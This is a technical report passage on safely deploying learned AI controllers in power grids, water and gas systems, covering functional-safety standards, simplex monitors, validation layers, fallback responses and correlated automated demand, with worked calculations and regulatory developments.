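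### Learned models inside protection

A relay already works like a simple classifier that uses thresholds to decide whether there is a fault. In its report, PSRC asks why a learned model would do better with the same measurements, or, if the model instead uses abstract patterns with no clear relation to the physics, why those should work. PSRC opposes replacing proven methods without a clear justification, even if those methods sometimes fail, and suggests using learned models to complement them.

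One of the two applications that the report describes as already in use helps decide when to reconnect a line. Many faults disappear once the current stops, so breakers often disconnect only the faulted phase and reconnect it about a second later. But the two live phases can sustain a weaker "secondary arc" at the fault, and reconnecting too early brings the fault back. A small neural network is used to detect this arc from the voltage of the disconnected phase. The product combines the network's output with the results of older algorithms, so an error in that output does not necessarily cause a wrong decision. In one recorded case, detecting the end of the arc could have cut the waiting time from 1.2 to 0.5 seconds. The network is not used to clear the original fault.

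The other application searches for good settings for distance relays, which estimate how far away a fault is. One utility has used it. The application simulates faults in normal operation and after the loss of one element. The search runs before anyone loads the settings, so engineers have time to examine the result.

### The chance of failing on demand

Functional safety engineering deals with safeguards that must work when a hazard arises. Its general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies it to process industries such as refineries and chemical plants. Both standards cover safety functions, each of which responds to a specific hazardous event by bringing equipment to a safe state or keeping it there.

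The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that has to act no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of average probability of failure on demand (PFD).

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A safety function can be broken for months before anyone needs it. For a single device, engineers often use this approximation:

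PFD = λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and T is the time between tests. A failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

If a steam turbine's generator suddenly loses its connection to the grid, nothing absorbs the turbine's power, and the turbine can spin fast enough to break apart. An overspeed trip is designed to prevent this, using a speed sensor, a logic unit and a valve that shuts off the steam. Their hidden dangerous failure rates might be 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.0075 per year, or 0.01 in total. With a full test every year, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. With a test every four years, it rises to 0.02, which is only SIL 1. The valve accounts for three-quarters of the PFD, so a more sophisticated logic unit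 would barely reduce it.

The danger also depends on how often the turbine needs the trip. At one demand every ten years, the trip would fail when needed about 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. If an AI controller ran the plant badly enough to cause one demand a year, the trip would fail when needed once in 200 years, ten times as often, even though it was as reliable as before. A utility that relies on protection to catch an AI system's mistakes should therefore count how often the system's commands trigger it.

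The formula covers components that fail at random, but not programming errors or wrong settings, which cause a failure every time the same conditions arise. A routine test that uses the same wrong setting would not reveal the mistake.

Engineers might try to estimate the failure rate of a learned model inside a safety function by testing it. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.01 takes about 300 trials without a failure, by the 3/n rule, and showing that it is below 0.001 takes about 3,000. The trials would have to resemble real emergencies, and a plant that has one emergency every ten years cannot supply many examples.

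### International standards for AI in safety functions

The main reference on this problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards has since adopted unchanged. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It says that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

TR 5469 gives an example of how to classify AI by its use. At level A, AI is part of a working safety function, and at level B, engineers use AI only to develop the function. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, AI cannot affect the safety function because it is sufficiently separate from the function and other controls limit its behaviour.

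The technology itself falls into one of three classes. Existing standards are enough for class I, while class II needs additional methods. No known methods reduce the risk of class III sufficiently, so there is no accepted way to use it at levels A to C. But at level D, existing safety concepts apply to all three classes.

TR 5469 says deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III. A large language model would probably be in class III, so a utility could use one to control a power station only at level D. Wiring the overspeed trip separately would not be enough to reach level D, because a controller that increases the number of demands on the trip matches TR 5469's example of level C.

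ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The first part, on requirements, will cover the use of conventional safety functions to protect systems that contain AI, which a power station with a learned controller would need. DIN, the German standards body, still lists this part as a project in its entry *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. No part appears to have come out by early October 2026.

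### Handing over while recovery is still possible

Protection devices act once a measurement has crossed a limit, while the simplex design is meant to act earlier. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the equipment, and a simpler baseline controller that engineers have verified is ready to take over. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the baseline controller could still recover, and hands control to it while it still can. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) cites a 1998 paper that used the design to upgrade control software on running systems.

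A state is recoverable if the baseline controller could take over in that state and keep the equipment safe from then on. A state can be within every limit and still not be recoverable. Suppose an overhead line must stay below 100°C and can warm by up to 2°C a minute. The baseline controller needs four minutes to reduce the flow, during which the line could warm by 8°C, so the line is recoverable only up to 92°C. If the monitor checks once a minute, it has to hand over at 90°C, because the line could reach 92°C by the next check. If it checks every five minutes, it has to hand over at 82°C, which leaves the advanced controller a smaller temperature range to work in.

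Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the condition exactly. The advanced controller may stay in charge only if both of these hold:

1. No state that the equipment could pass through before the next check is unsafe.
2. Every state that it could be in at the next check is recoverable.

If either fails, the monitor immediately hands control to the fallback controller. Equipment that starts in a recoverable state then stays safe, because at each check the monitor either confirms that the next state will be recoverable or hands over control while the current state still is.

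Working out every reachable state can take too long for fast equipment. Damare and colleagues instead use a barrier function h, which is positive in states that they have proved recoverable. The monitor predicts the value of h at the next check and subtracts the largest possible error in the prediction:

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) > 0

Here x is the present state, u is the action the advanced controller proposes, ĥ is the predicted value and λ is now the largest prediction error. The state must also be far enough inside its operating range to stay there until the next check, because the error bound applies only within that range.

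The researchers tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar installation, which had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts, and the monitor checked it every 3.2 milliseconds. In one test, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Across 100 runs, the monitor handed over control about three checks, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit. In ordinary runs, the monitor never had to intervene, and the network settled the voltage in 68 to 81 milliseconds, while the baseline controller took 102 to 116. The network ran on a computer outside the simulator, and each exchange of data took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the time between checks, so a monitor at a similar distance would have received its data too late.

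The monitor returns control to the neural network only when h is likely to stay positive for several more checks, so control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth. Meanwhile, the network can learn from the mistake that caused the handover. Under TR 5469's classification, learning during operation is possible only at level D, so the monitor and the baseline controller would have to be fully separate from the network.

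The proof covers a mathematical model of a microgrid with at most three power sources, and it assumes the monitor knows the true state. Proving that one baseline controller could recover a whole transmission grid would be much harder. Simplex seems more practical for a single battery, solar plant or microgrid.

### Google's cooling control and its successors

An AI system that DeepMind and Google built in 2016 to recommend cooling settings for Google's data centres was an early industrial example with several of these features. Operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out, so the companies let a later version control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the later version worked. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict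 the effects of possible actions. The system discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain or that broke the operators' constraints, and sent the best of the rest to the data centre. A local control system then checked them against its own constraints.

Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the original rule-based controls would take over. If the AI system violated a safety constraint, the cooling moved smoothly to a neutral state. A simplex monitor would have handed over control before the violation. Waiting for a violation is more acceptable in cooling than in voltage control, because temperatures usually change slowly and operators can set the constraints well below the point of damage. Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30% after nine months, up from 12% at launch. These are the company's own figures, measured against past performance. Gamble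 and Gao did not report in the post how often the local system rejected an action or the fallback took over.

DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to try a similar method in other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports three-month trials at two sites, with savings of 9% and 13% compared with Trane's rule-based controllers. The local system could change an unsafe action before passing it on. The AI system had to meet 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. Sometimes the constraints on actions conflicted so that no action was allowed, and engineers had to work out with the building's managers which ones were necessary. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too.

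Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI system and the rule-based controller to make the comparison fair. This also meant the fallback ran regularly, so many faults in it would have shown up within days. A fallback that sits idle for a year can fail unnoticed, like the turbine's steam valve, and the same λ × T / 2 formula applies to its random failures.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two trials as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Other companies have used learned controllers for cooling. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) mentions one at the network sites of the telecoms company TELUS and another in a large commercial building in northern Europe.

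### What should follow a refusal

TR 5469 gives switching off the power as an example of a fail-safe action. That suits a factory robot, but on a grid it could cut off the customers the check was supposed to protect. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe state for each piece of equipment and each type of failure. A turbine spinning too fast should shut down, while an overloaded line needs its flow reduced.

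Suppose the southern line in the two-line example has failed, leaving the northern line 25 MW over its limit. As in the earlier timeline, protection will disconnect the northern line at 10:20 unless the power stations start moving 60 MW of generation from west to east by 10:08. The AI system proposes this move, but at 10:02 the validation layer refuses it because a reading from the eastern power station is out of date. The layer could then respond in four ways.

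| Response | Effect on the northern line | When the response is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Block the command | Stays overloaded and trips at 10:20 | The present state is safe without the action |
| Hold the last approved setting | Stays overloaded, and the flow could rise with demand | Communication fails briefly and conditions are steady |
| Hand over to the fallback | The flow falls below the limit if the fallback starts by 10:08 | Engineers have tested the fallback, and it does not need the doubtful data |
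| Escalate to an operator | Depends on a decision by 10:08 | Somebody has time to decide |

Blocking a command leaves other controls free to act, whereas holding the last setting keeps a value in place that may soon be wrong. If a half-full 100 MWh battery keeps following an old instruction to discharge at 50 MW, it will be empty in an hour. A held setting therefore needs an expiry time and a fallback that takes over when it expires.

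Escalation has a similar weakness. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) say in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that control-room staff will accept a new tool only if they can take manual control when it malfunctions. But an operator dealing with 40 alarms may not look at the refused proposal within six minutes. The layer could alert the operator at 10:02 and start the fallback at 10:08 if nobody has responded. The fallback might move generation east in small steps, continuing only while the northern line's own meter shows the flow falling, so it would not need the out-of-date reading.

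The best available remedy may break a rule. If the eastern power station could not produce more, disconnecting some customers in the east might be the only way to keep the line from tripping. A layer that rejected every action that cuts off customers would block this step, and more customers could lose power when the line tripped. During an emergency, the layer has to compare each action with what will happen if nobody acts.

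## Decisions that are safe alone and harmful together

A consequence check usually tests one proposal at a time, with everything else on the grid held fixed. Suppose a line has 25 MW of spare capacity, and two AI agents each propose a change that would add 20 MW to it. If the validation layer checks both proposals against the same state estimate, it approves both, and the line ends up 15 MW over its limit.

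Within one control room, the layer can prevent this by subtracting the capacity each approved action uses from the spare capacity before it checks the next one. Telecoms engineers use similar conflict detection for programs that share a network. The problem is harder when the actions come from different companies, or from thousands of devices that never send anyone a proposal.

### 100,000 chargers and one price signal

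Suppose an aggregator, a company that controls many small devices as one fleet, manages 100,000 electric-car chargers of 7 kW each. The electricity price drops at midnight, so the aggregator's software starts them all then. One charger uses about as much power as two or three kettles, so a check on any single charger would approve starting it. Together, the chargers add 700 MW of demand.

Power stations cannot raise their output instantly, so the frequency starts to fall, as it does after a power station fails. Its initial rate of change, df/dt, is:

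df/dt = −ΔP × f₀ / (2 × E)

ΔP is now the sudden increase in demand, and f₀ is again the normal frequency. E is the energy stored in the rotation of all the machines connected to the grid, equal to H × S in the formula for a failed power station. The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so slowing down by 1% releases about 2% of the energy. In a 50 Hz grid with 150 GW-seconds of stored energy, the chargers cause a change of:

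df/dt = −0.7 × 50 / (2 × 150) ≈ −0.12 Hz per second

One charger alone would change the frequency by about a millionth of a hertz per second.

The fall slows as governors respond, and a grid that keeps reserves for the loss of a large power station would probably withstand an extra 700 MW of demand. But those reserves would already be in use if a power station failed a minute later. If five aggregators of the same size followed the same price, they would add 3,500 MW and the frequency would initially fall by 0.58 Hz per second. Better optimisation makes this more likely, because every program that finds the cheapest quarter of an hour chooses the same one.

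Large electricity users in Texas probably already respond together to expected peaks. ERCOT allocates transmission costs according to each customer's demand during the 15-minute interval when grid demand is highest in each of four summer months, so customers save money by using less when they expect a peak. Nieboer (2026), in the energy analyst's newsletter *Load at Play*, infers that some were likely doing so around 22 July 2026, when demand reached a preliminary record of 91.1 GW. His team had sent out alerts beforehand. Lower demand at the peak would have helped the grid, but a wrong alert would also reach many customers at once.

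### Controllers that correct the same error

Controllers can also interfere with each other when each one is trying to help. Suppose demand in a region is 100 MW above its target, and an aggregator's controller removes half of the excess it measures in every cycle. Now suppose several aggregators use the same controller, read the same measurement and act at the same moment. If n controllers each remove a fraction k of the excess e, the excess in the next cycle is:

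e(next) = (1 − n × k) × e(now)

With k = 0.5, the excess changes as follows. A negative number means that demand is below the target.

| Number of controllers | Start | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 3 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 50 MW | 25 MW | 12.5 MW |
| 2 | 100 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 4 | 100 MW | −100 MW | 100 MW | −100 MW |
| 5 | 100 MW | −150 MW | 225 MW | −337.5 MW |

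The excess shrinks only if n × k is between 0 and 2. Every controller in the table would pass a test on its own, and the fifth aggregator to join could not know that it had pushed n × k out of that range. Real controllers do not act in perfect unison and fleets have limited capacity, so the swings would not grow forever. Automatic generation control avoids the problem because one program measures the error and gives each generator a share of the correction. Competing aggregators have no such program unless the system operator provides one.

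### Shared forecasts and shared software

Operators who rely on the same model tend to be wrong at the same time. Suppose 25 utilities each forecast demand with a typical error of σ = 40 MW. The typical error in their total is:

σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of utilities and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The total error is 200 MW at ρ = 0, about 570 MW at ρ = 0.3 and 1,000 MW at ρ = 1. Each utility sees the same 40 MW error in all three cases, so it cannot detect the difference from its own records. A more accurate shared model could increase the total error. If it cut each utility's error to 30 MW but made previously independent errors identical, the total would rise from 200 to 750 MW.

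A software update can link devices in the same way. If a faulty version made one vendor's chargers restart together, the change in demand would affect every utility with those chargers, much as a faulty security update disabled computers around the world in 2024. An ordinary N-1 study would not include this event, because a software version is not an element of the grid. To include it, engineers would have to treat the vendor's whole fleet as a single element.

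Reviews of AI in electricity trading have a similar gap. In November 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, published its first compliance guidance on the subject. According to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), the guidance recommends that companies regularly audit their AI trading strategies and test them on past data. It concentrates on market manipulation. A test on past prices shows how one company's strategy would have performed, but not what would happen if twenty competitors used it too.

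### RAND's simulations of a grid with more AI

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens as more operators gain AI. It is a working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, and has not been formally peer reviewed. It adapts an earlier model in which generators choose how much power to produce and load aggregators choose how much to consume. Generators pay production costs, aggregators benefit from consumption, and everyone pays a penalty if total production and total consumption do not match. The grid's overall score is the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and the penalty.

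At each step, the program picks one operator at random to reconsider its action, unless a simulated communications failure has cut that operator off. The operator chooses action a with probability:

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

Here u(a) is the operator's payoff from action a if nobody else changes, and the sum covers every action a′ open to it. T sets how strongly the operator favours the best action. If the operator has only two actions and their payoffs differ by 2/T, it picks the worse one about 12% of the time.

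In the main experiment, operators with AI could pick any action, while those without it could pick only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each type, and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps.

With one AI operator of each type, the score rose slowly towards its maximum, which is near zero. With three, it rose faster and stayed fairly stable. With six or more, it rose faster still, but in some runs it then fell towards about −4.5 million. This happened in more runs as the number of AI operators increased. In a baseline version where every operator had the full choice of actions, no run that reached this lower level recovered.

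The falls began with occasional bad choices. An operator with the full range of actions can make a very large mistake, and the next operator may be unable to compensate. Operators without AI also made mistakes, but these were small and easy to correct, and the working paper credits these operators with steadying the grid. RAND's article for general readers says they struggled to make sense of other operators' unexpected moves, but the model does not include any such confusion.

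When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI operators to small moves as well, the score settled at about −970,000. That was far better than −4.5 million, but much worse than the average of about −15,000 with one unrestricted AI operator of each type. In this model, limiting everyone's moves stabilized the grid but considerably reduced performance.

The experiment is weak evidence about real grids. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from. Their version has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, so a low score represents poor economic performance, not a blackout. They also tested three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger preference for the best action), and none caused a similar fall in the score. The danger in the model comes from many operators that can make large moves and sometimes choose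 badly, so people with the same freedom would pose the same danger.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Grids have already lost more than 1,000 MW of demand within seconds when automatic protection switched data centres to backup power. Servers are sensitive to voltage, so the protection acts when the voltage leaves a set range. Some of these data centres run AI models, but AI did not choose to disconnect them, and PJM traces the disconnections to protection settings.

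The largest event in PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., happened on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 a.m. The line's protection worked correctly, but data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. Losing so much demand raised the voltage, which made data centres using another 1,099 MW disconnect. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that the disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago.

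PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, somewhat less than the two waves combined. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. In the smaller grid of the charger example, losing 3,800 MW of demand would initially make the frequency rise by 0.63 Hz per second.

PJM also recorded losses of about 1,500 MW in July 2024 and February 2025. POWER, a trade magazine, reports that one line suffered six successive faults in the 2024 event and that the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz. It also cites a review of 26 events in Texas in which cryptocurrency mines' consumption fell by 17% to 95% within milliseconds of a fault.

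Each data centre protected its own servers, which is a reasonable decision for its owner. The second wave in July 2026 was a real case of automatic systems reacting to each other. An N-1 study that simulated only the loss of the line would have missed both waves. A study that included the data centres would have to go through these steps:

1. Simulate the fault and calculate the voltage at each data centre.
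2. Remove the demand of every data centre whose protection would operate at that voltage.
3. Calculate the voltages again, and repeat until no more data centres disconnect.

The study would miss the second wave if it stopped after the second step. It also needs each data centre's real settings, including how long the voltage must stay outside its range. It needs a dynamic simulation as well, because everything happens within seconds.

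### New rules for computational loads

NERC asked US and Canadian grid companies about these risks in 2025. Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*, reports that many companies had no specific procedures for large loads and did not coordinate their protection. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions concerning computational loads, its term for data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar facilities. Grid planners should collect data on how fast each facility's demand can change and when its protection operates. They should also study faults that could disconnect many facilities at once, and review a facility again if its settings or use change. Operators should be able to contact these facilities and send them instructions.

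Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the alert is not a mandatory standard, and they face no penalties if they don't complete its actions. FERC therefore ordered NERC on 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, to file the first mandatory standards by 31 December. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The order left the size threshold and technical limits to NERC.

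In August, NERC (2026) released draft standards for studies and modelling data, operational communications, and protection and disturbance monitoring. The drafts passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They cover computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). An earlier draft of the criteria for deciding which companies to register used thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV. In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards need FERC's approval before they become mandatory.

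These first standards would not have required the Virginia data centres to stay connected. PJM expects NERC to address ride-through, the ability to keep running through a brief disturbance, in 2027, but is trying to move sooner itself. Its September draft, *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026), covers facilities that total at least 50 MW at 100 kV or more. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM also wants existing data centres to adjust their settings. PJM filed ride-through provisions with FERC in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Texas already has a ride-through rule, and Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* says a draft NERC paper recommends it as a baseline for other regions.

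All of these rules concern computing facilities, so they would not cover a fleet of 100,000 car chargers. Such a fleet could change demand by 700 MW, even though no single site in it is near 50 MW.

### Where a check could limit the total

Four kinds of check could limit combined effects. Each depends on a different organisation.

| Check | Who could impose it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the size and speed of an aggregator's changes | System operator, through connection or market rules | Slower response to prices and less income for the aggregator |
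| Random delays in devices | Government, through product rules, or the manufacturer | A few minutes' wait for customers |
| Staged software updates | Utilities and aggregators, through contracts with vendors | Later fixes and more versions to support |
| A system operator's view of total automated response | Regulator, by requiring companies to share data | Data links, extra studies and disclosure of commercial information |

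A limit on size, or volume cap, has to start from what the whole grid can withstand. If the system operator wants price changes to move the frequency by no more than 0.05 Hz per second, the largest sudden change in demand is:

ΔP = 2 × E × 0.05 / f₀ = 2 × 150 × 0.05 / 50 = 0.3 GW

Five aggregators could then have 60 MW each. If the operator tested each one separately and let each change demand by 300 MW, together they could change demand by 1,500 MW and frequency by 0.25 Hz per second. The 300 MW total must shrink when wind and solar power replace spinning generators. With 100 GW-seconds of stored energy, it would be 200 MW.

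A ramp cap limits how fast demand changes. Under a cap of 50 MW a minute, the 700 MW charger fleet would take 14 minutes to reach full power. The cap should apply only to responses to price, because batteries that operators pay to stop a fall in frequency have to act within about a second.

Random delays need no central control. If each charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes, about 167 start each second and demand rises by 1.2 MW per second, which ordinary frequency control can easily follow. Great Britain has required new home and workplace chargers to have such a delay since 2022, with a default maximum of ten minutes. The average wait of five minutes would postpone about 0.6 kWh of charging per car. Most cars would finish a little later, but if a car needed the entire cheap period and electricity cost 20 cents more per kWh afterwards, its owner would pay about 12 cents extra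 a night.

Random delays spread out when cars start charging but do not reduce the total load. Cars charge for hours, so all 700 MW would be in use after ten minutes, and a hundred chargers on one street would still draw 700 kW from a transformer that might be able to supply only 500 kW. The delays also have to differ between devices. If a programming error gave every device the same seven-minute delay, the whole fleet would still start together.

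Delaying a data centre's disconnection could expose its servers to harmful voltages, so how long it can be required to stay connected depends on its equipment. Reconnections are easier to stagger. In its alert, NERC asks planners to find out when facilities would return to the grid, which would let operators agree a sequence with them.

With staged updates, a vendor might send new software to 1% of the chargers, then 10%, then all of them. A fault that switched every updated charger at once would switch 7 MW in the first stage and 70 MW in the second. Staging limits the damage only if the fault appears before the next stage begins. A fault that depends on a particular date or a rare drop in frequency could pass through every stage undetected and then affect the whole fleet. Waiting a week between stages would also leave 90% of the chargers without a security fix for two weeks.

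The system operator's view is the only one of the four that can cover several aggregators, vendors and types of device together. For a possible signal s, such as a price drop or a voltage dip, the operator would check that:

|Σ ΔPᵢ(s)| ≤ L

Here ΔPᵢ(s) is the change company i's automated systems would make in response to the signal, and L is the largest total change the grid can withstand. The operator would also need separate limits for local lines and transformers. Companies may not want to reveal their trading strategies, but they could report how much they would respond to a set of standard signals without explaining how their software works. These reports would need checking against measurements, because a software update or a new tariff could change the response.

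RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system. These reports would help an operator find fleets that use the same model, but they would not have revealed the risk in Virginia, where the operator needed to know the voltages at which ordinary protection would disconnect the data centres.

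## Where checks would sit in water, gas, nuclear, telecoms and finance

If a check blocks a command on a power grid, an overload can remain in place, and operators have only minutes to find another remedy. Operators of other infrastructure sometimes have hours. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* compares railways, air traffic and electricity, and finds that the decisions are similar but their impacts are specific to each sector.

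Four properties largely determine where a check should go and how thorough it can be. The table gives rough values for typical systems.

| Sector | How fast harm develops | Storage that gives time to react | Whether stopping is safe | Predictive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Seconds to minutes | Almost none in the wires | Often not | Good if the records are right |
| Water | Minutes for pressure, hours to days for quality | Tanks, often about a day's demand | Not if it cuts supply for firefighting | Good for flow, weaker for chemistry |
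| Gas | Hours for low pressure, seconds to minutes for high pressure | Gas in the pipes, often several hours' worth | For a short time | Good |
| Nuclear | Seconds to hours | Cooling water, for minutes to hours | Yes, if cooling continues | Very good for conditions that engineers have studied |
| Telecoms | Seconds | None | Refusing a change usually is, but switching off equipment may not be | Good for radio coverage, poor for software faults |
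| Finance | Milliseconds to minutes | None, though capital absorbs losses | Usually, for a single order | Poor for prices, exact for the size of an order |

Slow harm and large storage leave time for a long simulation and a second opinion. A stock exchange leaves time only for simple arithmetic.

### Water: dosing and pumping

A water utility has to keep pressure and chlorine within limits. EPANET, a simulator from the US Environmental Protection Agency, calculates both across a network of pipes, so a utility could use it for a consequence check. Many utilities will already have a suitable model. A draft rule from the State of Oklahoma, for example, requires the designers of a waterworks to show by hydraulic analysis that pressure will stay at or above 25 pounds per square inch everywhere.

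Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WaterAdmin*, used EPANET to test a system in which a language model forecasts demand and a trained optimiser sets the pumps and valves. They did not let the language model control the pumps because it might propose physically impossible actions or respond too slowly. The test network had 97 nodes, and they measured pressure at 13 of them. The pressure limits were 20 and 100 psi.

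| Controller | Violations of the upper limit | Violations of the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with six-hour forecasts from the language model | 7.57% | 14.95% |
| Optimiser alone | 19.56% | 17.73% |
| EPANET's built-in rules | 93.49% | 3.09% |

The forecasts helped, but even the best version often broke the limits, because its training penalised violations without forbidding them. A check in front of the pumps would have refused many of its commands, so the choice of fallback would matter a lot. One candidate is a rule that switches pumps based on a tank's water level, which needs no forecast. The default controller in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test environments for learned controllers, works this way. But the built-in rules in the table kept pressure far too high, so engineers would first have to tune any such rule to their own network.

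Chlorine is harder to check because the effect of a command arrives late. Chlorine decays as water travels, and a common approximation is:

C = C₀ × e^(−k × t)

C₀ is the concentration leaving the treatment plant, t is the travel time and k is the decay rate. Suppose k is 0.05 per hour, the plant doses at 1.0 mg/L and water takes 24 hours to reach the farthest customer, where the utility wants at least 0.2 mg/L. One program proposes a lower dose to save chemicals. Another proposes slower pumping to save electricity, which would lengthen the travel time to 30 hours.

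| Proposal | Dose | Travel time | Chlorine at the farthest customer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower dose only | 0.8 mg/L | 24 hours | 0.24 mg/L | Release |
| Slower pumping only | 1.0 mg/L | 30 hours | 0.22 mg/L | Release |
| Both | 0.8 mg/L | 30 hours | 0.18 mg/L | Refuse |

A check that tested each proposal against present conditions would approve both the dosing and the pumping proposals, and a sensor at the far end would not show the shortfall until the next day. The check therefore has to assess dosing and pumping together.

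The check also needs a different model from the proposer's. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) trained chlorine controllers on a neural network that imitates the simulator EPANET, because EPANET was too slow for training. A check needs only one simulation per proposal, so it can use EPANET directly and avoid sharing the neural network's errors.

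A dosing fault close to the plant does harm much sooner. To add 1 mg/L to a flow of 100 litres per second, a dosing pump injects 100 mg of chlorine per second. If the flow meter is stuck at that reading and the true flow is 25 litres per second, the water leaves with 4 mg/L of added chlorine. J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024), which reproduces the US regulation, gives a maximum of 4.0 mg/L. That maximum applies to a yearly average, so the utility would need its own limit for individual readings. A separate chlorine sensor just after the injection point could stop the dosing pump, whatever the flow meter showed.

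The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives certain water systems that do not filter their water a choice between backup disinfection equipment and a device that automatically shuts off the supply when disinfectant falls below 0.2 mg/L. If the state decides that a shut-off would endanger health or interfere with firefighting, only the backup equipment is allowed. Stored water gives operators some time to fix a fault. The State of Connecticut's *Potable Water Storage Facilities* requires tanks to hold at least an average day's demand or 200 gallons per residential customer, whichever is greater.

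### Gas: slowing a compressor

Compressors push gas along a pipeline. When customers take out more than the compressors put in, the pressure falls gradually, so the pipe acts as a store. A pipeline 100 km long with an internal diameter of 0.9 m has a volume of about 63,600 m³. Each bar of pressure adds roughly that much gas, measured at atmospheric pressure. If the average pressure can safely fall from 60 to 45 bar, the usable store is 15 × 63,600, or about 950,000 m³.

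At 1 p.m., the compressors supply 500,000 m³ an hour and customers use the same amount. An AI controller proposes to save fuel by cutting supply by 100,000 m³ an hour until 5 p.m. A check based on present demand would find enough stored gas for nine and a half hours and approve the proposal.

But customers will use 700,000 m³ an hour from 5 to 9 p.m. Even with the compressors back at 500,000 m³ an hour, they will draw 800,000 m³ from the store over those four hours, and the slowdown will have left only 550,000 m³. The pipeline would reach its minimum pressure at about 7:45 p.m. The check therefore has to simulate the whole day, and could then approve a slowdown of no more than an hour and a half.

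Running out of gas is much worse than a brief power cut. If the pressure drops too far, flames in customers' appliances can go out, and unburned gas could escape when the pressure returns. Engineers therefore have to close the valve at every home, then come back later to reopen it and relight the appliances. Visiting 20,000 homes twice would take 200 engineers ten days if each made 20 visits a day.

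When the validation layer refuses a command, keeping the compressor at its last approved setting is often a good first response, since the stored gas leaves hours to find a better one. A wrong valve command can do harm much faster, by letting high-pressure gas into pipes built for low pressure. A mechanical regulator or an automatic shut-off valve must prevent this using its own pressure reading.

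### Nuclear: advice about a protection channel

Nuclear plants already separate the systems that run the reactor from the system that protects it. The protection system has its own sensors and shuts the reactor down when measurements cross a limit. An AI adviser can read plant data through a one-way link, which physically cannot carry a command back.

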